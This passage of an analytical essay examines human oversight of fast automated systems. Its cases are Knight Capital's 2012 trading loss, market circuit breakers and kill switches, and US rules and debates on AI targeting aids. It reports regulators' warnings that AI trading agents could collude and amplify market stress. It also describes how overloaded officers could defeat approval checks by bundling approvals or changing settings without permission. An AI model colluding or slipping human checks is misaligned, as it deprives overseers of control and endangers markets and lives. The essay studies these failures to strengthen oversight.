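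At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. They had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault at no cost, but somebody would have had to recognise the name of a function that had been out of use for nine years.

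After the opening, 212 small customer orders reached the faulty function. The router sent out millions of orders in response, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff immediately noticed a large position building up in an account for trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

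Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The fault was on the one server that lacked the code, but staff reasonably suspected the code itself, since new code often causes problems. Removing it exposed Power Peg on those seven servers too, and they began malfunctioning in the same way.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

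### Why 45 minutes wasn't enough

Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, compared with about one minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and they detected the problem almost immediately. But they tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still connected to the market. Supervision fails when diagnosis takes longer than the time to harm, as it did at Knight.

Knight's staff could have limited the losses without finding the cause, because disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders. But the firm had no procedure for deciding when to do that. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have kept them to about $50 million.

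An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than people did. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If they all went into that account, an automatic limit would have stopped the router within about a second, without anyone needing to know what Power Peg was.

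Knight had a warning of sorts in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could also send bad orders.

### Safeguards that act before people can

Several safeguards now stop or slow trading at machine speed and leave the diagnosis until afterwards.

Price bands block trades too far from the recent price. Shortly after the flash crash, the SEC introduced automatic pauses for shares in the S&P 500, and in 2013 exchanges began replacing them with bands. For most large companies during most of the day, the band runs from 5 percent below to 5 percent above the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The band makes a sale at a penny practically impossible. Bands protect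 less against an error that moves prices gradually, because the average moves too. Knight's orders helped move 37 stocks by more than 10 percent over 45 minutes, and a steady drift of that size could stay inside a 5 percent band.

Trading halts stop everyone for a fixed time, so people can look for the cause and buyers can return. But a harmless price move can also trigger one. Nearly 8,000 securities traded on the day of the flash crash. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a needless halt on any trading day, there would be about 200 such halts a year. That may be worth accepting to prevent crashes, but during each halt investors can't sell the security, and funds that hold it are harder to value.

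Halting one market can also deprive traders in another of information. On 24 August 2015 the E-mini fell to its 5 percent limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30, according to the SEC report reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Traders use E-mini prices to judge where share prices are heading, and they had no new ones for the last five minutes before the stock market opened.

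Pre-trade limits check each order before it leaves the broker. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight became the first firm the SEC punished under it, with a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). Comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in would have been a useful check, since millions of orders generated from 212 incoming orders would have stood out. The financial limit is hard to choose because a low one blocks legitimate trades on busy days and a high one allows a larger loss.

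A kill switch automatically disconnects a program from the market and usually cancels its waiting orders. This can leave a firm holding shares it meant to sell and customers with unfinished orders. Disconnecting all of Knight would have interrupted about a tenth of US share trading, but the faulty router handled only about 1 percent. If a firm can switch off one system at a time, a false alarm does much less harm, so the firm can act sooner.

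### Current rules and AI traders

European rules also rely on automatic controls. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing in February to make national supervision of algorithmic trading more consistent, covering pre-trade controls, testing and the use of AI. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that, under ESMA's reading of the law, trading counts as algorithmic even when a person is involved, if a computer sets any feature of an order other than where to send it.

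Regulators have become more worried about AI over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

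The main concern is that many agents will do the same thing at once. The committee's November assessment examined how markets might behave when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about traders who use a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

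Limits at individual firms would do little about this. If 20 firms' agents each decided to sell $205 million of futures for the same reason, their combined sales would equal the mutual fund's 2010 order, yet each firm might be within its own limit, and only someone watching the whole market could see the total.

In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Breeden considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. The Bank is working with other central banks on simulations to find out which features of agents make them herd. Breeden says this work can also explore whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

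### Why war is harder to pause

Exchanges can undo some mistakes. After the flash crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before that period. An investor who sold at half price therefore got nothing back. The SEC reported soon afterwards that the cancellations affected 286 shares and funds. During the crash, some firms had stopped trading partly because they feared that exchanges would cancel one side of a deal and leave them with the other. Knight still had to bear its loss. But all of this harm was financial, and a firm can repay money, whereas a missile strike that has killed someone cannot be undone.

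An exchange can also stop every participant at once. US rules normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. No authority can halt two opposing armies this way. Unlike a trading firm that withdrew in 2010, an air-defence battery that pauses alone may be hit while the attack continues. An enemy who learns what triggers the pause can also set it off deliberately. One-sided pauses are more practical for planned strikes on buildings, where a day's delay often does little harm.

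Limits set in advance on air-defence systems resemble pre-trade limits more closely, because they don't need the enemy's cooperation. A commander could, for instance, cap the number of interceptors a battery may fire in a minute before a person has to approve more. Like the limit Knight failed to connect, the cap would contain a malfunction before anyone understood it. But a simple counter can't distinguish 20 false tracks produced by a fault from a salvo of 20 real missiles, and a cap low enough to contain the fault could leave the battery unable to defend itself against the salvo.

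## Rules for human judgment and the dispute over keeping people in the loop

A commander who decides in advance what a battery may fire at has used some judgment, even if nobody approves the individual shots. American policy accepts this. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a weapon's use, which is a weaker demand than human approval of every attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop".

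### What Directive 3000.09 requires

"Appropriate levels" has no formal or agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a torpedo in the open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But without a written definition, an inspector can't measure whether a crew met the standard.

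Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or prompt an operator for more input. Its controls must show the system's status and which actions the operator and the machine will each perform. Testers could check whether the controls make this clear by pausing a simulation and asking operators what the system will do next. This would have exposed the misunderstanding of the officer in 2003 who ordered Patriot launchers readied without realizing that the order would set off a missile.

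An autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action, normally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive it. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, stressed that the directive sets requirements but bans no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for the reviews to be transparent and objected that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

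Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers human-supervised weapons that protect a crewed vehicle or an occupied base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave very little time to respond or send too many missiles at once. The targets must be equipment, such as missiles, and not people. These weapons must still pass tests and allow appropriate human judgment.

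The exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Patriot's automatic mode would seem to qualify when crews use it against ballistic missiles, but Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 despite that intended use. The exemption still makes sense for a ship's last line of defence, but it covers some of the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to correct an error.

### Why targeting software falls outside it

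The directive applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a program that only recommends targets. The missile that hits the target is usually classed as "semi-autonomous" because it attacks only what an operator has selected, regardless of how the operator made the selection. A program that recommends targets therefore doesn't need the two rounds of senior approval required for a machine that picks targets and fires by itself, even if the officer using the program always agrees with it.

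One reason to draw the line there is that the officer can refuse. Another is that a rule covering everything that influences a strike would include maps and weather forecasts. Aids are also subject to other rules. The law of war applies to the people who use them, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for documented methods and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But a congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons that recognise targets.

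The meaning of "selected" is also uncertain. An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the group, or who would be responsible if they hit something else. It is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan an operation and carry out several of its steps.

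In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to these aids. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. People would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. The software would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as they review weapons.

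An inspector could easily check whether there was a named person, a log and a legal opinion, but it would be much harder to check whether the work was done "carefully". At ten minutes per review, the required three reviews per target would take 500 hours for 1,000 targets. A staff with 100 hours would have to cut the list to 200 targets or each review to two minutes. The memo doesn't specify which, and under pressure a staff would probably shorten the reviews unless the rule set a minimum length.

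Rapid software changes are another difficulty. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms or intended environment take it outside what officials approved. In 2022, companies retrained Maven's algorithms overnight to find Russian tanks in snow. A slow review of each change would have left analysts with software that didn't work, so a rule for aids would need a quicker test for routine updates.

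### The changes under way in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Any audits would then mostly be internal, and commanders can keep such findings to themselves. The Minab inquiry, for example, has not been published.

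Congress may set its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that operators have ways to intervene, enough data to monitor the system, and a fail-safe that lets them take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and a central file of failures and near misses. The provisions cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to some decision aids.

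The file of near misses could be especially useful, since it would include cases like the friendly aircraft that escaped Patriot radars in 2003. Checking the new rules would be difficult because the Pentagon has proposed cutting its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

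### What governments have agreed internationally

A group of government experts at the United Nations has been discussing autonomous weapons for about a decade and keeps revising a draft called the "rolling text". According to *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), the draft refers to automation bias, as does a separate political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. These references are progress because they acknowledge that a person's presence doesn't guarantee a check. But an army can't work out from them how many cases it may give each reviewer.

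In 2023 the United Nations called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Countries have not agreed on one, partly because they disagree about how to define such weapons, according to Just Security. Diplomats' phrases for human control are also ambiguous. "Meaningful human control" could describe an officer who studies a target for an hour or, on a generous reading, one who set the software's limits a year earlier. Other countries couldn't tell from a missile's flight which had happened.

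Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, offer a more precise standard for decision aids. The person must be able to judge whether the AI's information is true, weigh its recommendation, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and reject it. They want a treaty that sets this standard or, failing that, rules in each country's military manuals.

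### Keeping approval and making it real

Supporters of human approval have several good arguments. A person can notice errors that no person would make, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign because someone put tape on it, and an enemy will look for such weaknesses. Approval also gives investigators someone to question, and the law of war requires attackers to take precautions. Most supporters accept that approval often fails in practice and want conditions that would make it work.

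The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must act without delay. ARI bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of automated driving. According to the study, people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation, and gain little from extra time after about seven.

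Software could enforce a five-second minimum exactly and log whether it had done so. But the officers who checked Lavender's names reportedly spent 20 seconds on each, four times that minimum, and at five seconds each they could have approved all 37,000 names in 51 hours. A driver can understand a road faster than an officer can find out whether a man is a fighter. ARI also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process a recommendation and override it, which is a strong objection to a minimum of five. ARI defends the five-second minimum as a necessary condition, alongside training and better displays.

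ARI says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute, and they still fired, because they had no other evidence. A rule requiring a minimum amount of evidence would therefore be more useful than one requiring a minimum amount of time. For a strike on a building, the rule could require a recent image and one source that doesn't depend on the target database.

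The reviewer also needs the skill to judge the evidence. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who formally made changes to Pentagon cloud systems for engineers in China because Pentagon rules restrict foreigners' access. The escorts often didn't understand the code they were installing, so extra time would not have helped them much.

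Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time pressure that comes from the threat and time pressure that commanders create. Their example of the second kind is Israel's targeting in Gaza. Anonymous officers said that the targeting division went from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Commanders can remove this pressure by changing how they reward staff.

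Nuclear early warning is their example of the first kind, since a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Faster AI detection would give leaders more time to think, as some planners hope, only if any extra checking took less time than the AI saved. If a warning comes four minutes sooner but takes six minutes longer to verify, leaders lose two minutes. Leaders have to verify warnings from older systems too, so AI loses time only if its warnings need more checking. They may well need more, because it is hard to explain why a neural network raised an alarm.

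If a person must genuinely approve every case, any case that no one has time to review must wait. A staff with 1,000 proposed strikes and time to check 300 would carry out no more than 300. It is reasonable to ask this of operators if commanders accept the smaller number, but not if they keep demanding all 1,000.

Auditors can measure compliance, but not from how often reviewers reject recommendations. A perfect reviewer of 1,000 recommendations will reject 20 if the aid is right 98 percent of the time, but only one if it is right 99.9 percent of the time. In the second case, the reviewer's record will look almost the same as that of someone who approves everything. Auditors could tell the two apart by adding 50 files with known faults to the queue and withdrawing them before anyone assigned a weapon. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors would reject about 45 of them. At ten minutes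 each, the planted files would take a little over eight hours to review. They might also keep reviewers alert, because people catch more of a system's failures when it fails more often.

### Exercising judgment beforehand

Kahn, who also worked on the aircraft-recognition experiments, thinks the phrase "human in the loop" gives people a false sense of security. Militaries have never insisted on direct human control of every machine. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible and watches closely. In Kahn's view, people exercise judgment when they design a system, test it, train its users and decide where it may operate. Militaries are well placed to do this because they control their users'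 training and procedures far more than a software company can.

Human control adds risk to a catapult launch, but the catapult is an unusually favourable case for automation. Each launch is much like the last, engineers understand the physics, and nobody is trying to deceive the computer. A targeting system has to work in new places against an enemy who studies it. Three hundred trials without an error would suggest an error rate below about 1 percent, which would still allow up to 130 wrong strikes in a campaign of 13,000. The enemy could also change tactics after the trials, making them a poor guide to the system's error rate in use.

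This approach gives an overloaded operator the least to do, because they don't have to judge each case. But they must still notice when conditions move outside those the testers covered, and people are often slow to see that a reliable system has got worse. It would help if the system checked whether conditions were still within its approved limits and stopped when they weren't.

An inspector can also check most of this work. They can see whether test reports, training records and written limits exist, and use data from the weapon to check whether a commander used it outside its limits. It is harder to judge whether the limits were wise, and that may become clear only after an accident.

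### When operators can't keep up

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, doubt that human approval can survive in fast, intense warfare. In an essay for the college's publication War Room, they compare the approving officer to Lucille Ball's character in a television comedy, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, she hides the unwrapped chocolates in her clothes. Her supervisor sees none go past unwrapped and orders the belt to run faster.

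They expect officers to cope in three main ways. Some will bundle many small recommendations into one approval. Others will defer to the AI without following the required checks. A third group will change the system's settings without permission, for example by lowering the priority of some decisions, hiding detail or letting the AI handle more cases alone. Each of these clears the backlog, and people would still claim to be in control, but one officer's shortcut can disrupt other parts of a closely linked system.

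Bundling could easily mislead an auditor. An officer who has one hour to review 600 recommendations has six seconds for each. If the software groups them into 20 packages of 30, the log will show three minutes per approval, although the officer still has only six seconds per target. An audit would have to record how many targets each approval covered. It could also record every change to the settings, or the system could block unauthorized changes.

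Hill and Gerras rely on reasoning, psychology and reports about Lavender, but present no experiment. Their prediction is plausible because it fits the mathematical model in which a reviewer with a growing queue lets lower-risk cases pass unread. But their argument assumes that nobody can slow the decisions down, which doesn't fit Lavender well, because the army could have reviewed Lavender's list more slowly.

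They conclude that AI with the power to kill without human intervention is "probably inevitable", and suggest that an AI built to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person with an ordinary decision aid. The comparison is unfair because engineers could build the same sensitivity into the aid. They also cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. If officers react to targets in the same way, aids could make them more willing to strike, but a study of hiring can't show whether they do.

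### The cost of waiting

The Cipher Brief's article argues that the speed of a decision depends on its slowest step. If one side lets machines decide and the other waits for a person, the second side may lose before its safeguards can help. The article also argues that human review adds little safety unless the reviewer repeats the AI's work, which cancels much of the AI's advantage. The worst arrangement is a person who approves everything, because the military accepts the delay and gets no protection. In that case, commanders should either slow the system enough for the person to properly review its decisions or admit that it is autonomous and design controls for an autonomous system.

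Jamming is the hardest case for supporters of human approval, because a drone that needs permission to attack cannot do so once the enemy has cut its radio link. Ukrainian intelligence reported that in February 2025 Russia deployed a drone, the V2U, that can choose and attack targets without a link. ARI accepts that jamming is the strongest case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can call back a weapon that has lost contact.

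In many other cases approval adds little delay, because people can review a target while something else is happening. If an aircraft needs 20 minutes to reach its target, a ten-minute review can take place during the flight without delaying it. ARI quotes the researcher Paul Scharre, who argues that people could often authorise targets without much delay if they left the steering to the weapon. Speed also helps only if the decisions are good enough. Patriot's errors in 2003 led the US Air Force to restrict the system's use, which left the Army without some of its own defences.

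The article offers little evidence about how far rival militaries have removed human approval. An exercise could test its main claim by having the same force fight with and without an approval step and comparing its losses and wrong engagements in each case. The operator's workload would fall if machines decided, but someone would still have to choose which decisions to hand over to them.

### Dividing tasks by whether people can undo them

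The Cipher Brief's article proposes treating reversible and irreversible actions differently, and begins with cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who takes three days to approve a repair now leaves the flaw open longer than attackers typically need. The directive does not apply here because it excludes cyber capabilities.

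Isolating a computer is a simple example of a reversible action. If software suspects an intruder, it can cut the machine off from the network at once, and a person can reconnect it later. A strike can't be undone. But delay can also do permanent damage, because nobody can take back data once an intruder has copied it. Deciding whether to wait for a person therefore requires asking both whether the action can be undone and whether the damage from delay can be.

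| Decision | Can people undo a wrong action? | Can people make up for a delay? | What to do if nobody can review it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence files for later study | Yes | Usually | Let the software continue |
| Isolating an office computer | Usually | Not if an intruder steals data | Isolate it, then review |
| Striking a fixed building | No | Usually | Wait |
| Firing at a missile seconds from a ship | No | No | Follow limits set beforehand |

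The rule is clear for the first three decisions but doesn't settle the fourth, where people still have to compare how harmful the two errors would be.

Reversible actions can also create more work than people can handle. Suppose a network has 1,000 alerts a day, each on a different computer, and 5 percent are real. If a missed intruder is 50 times as bad as an hour's needless isolation, the software should isolate any computer with more than about a 2 percent chance of intrusion, which here means all 1,000. At ten minutes per review, analysts need 167 hours to check them. A team of five working eight hours each can review 240, which leaves 760 computers offline at the end of the day.

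The needless isolation then lasts much longer than an hour. If it lasts a 40-hour working week, it does 40 times as much harm, and the threshold rises to 44 percent, so isolating a computer on a 5 percent alert is no longer worthwhile. The action is reversible in practice only if someone has time to reverse it. An attacker could exploit this by setting off false alerts, much as an enemy could deliberately trigger an automatic pause. Some computers, such as those that monitor hospital patients or run an air-defence radar, may be too important to isolate even for a minute.

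Compliance with this rule is fairly easy to measure. Defenders can practise reconnecting computers and time how long it takes, and the log can show how many stayed offline and for how long. For irreversible actions, auditors would still need the planted files to find out whether the approvals were real.

A series of reversible steps can also end in an irreversible one. An analyst can remove a building from a target list at any time before the missile lands, so each earlier step may seem safe to automate. Someone could have corrected the old military label on the school in Minab at any time in about ten years. To prevent such a strike, someone would have to check the target against fresh evidence while there was still time to cancel.
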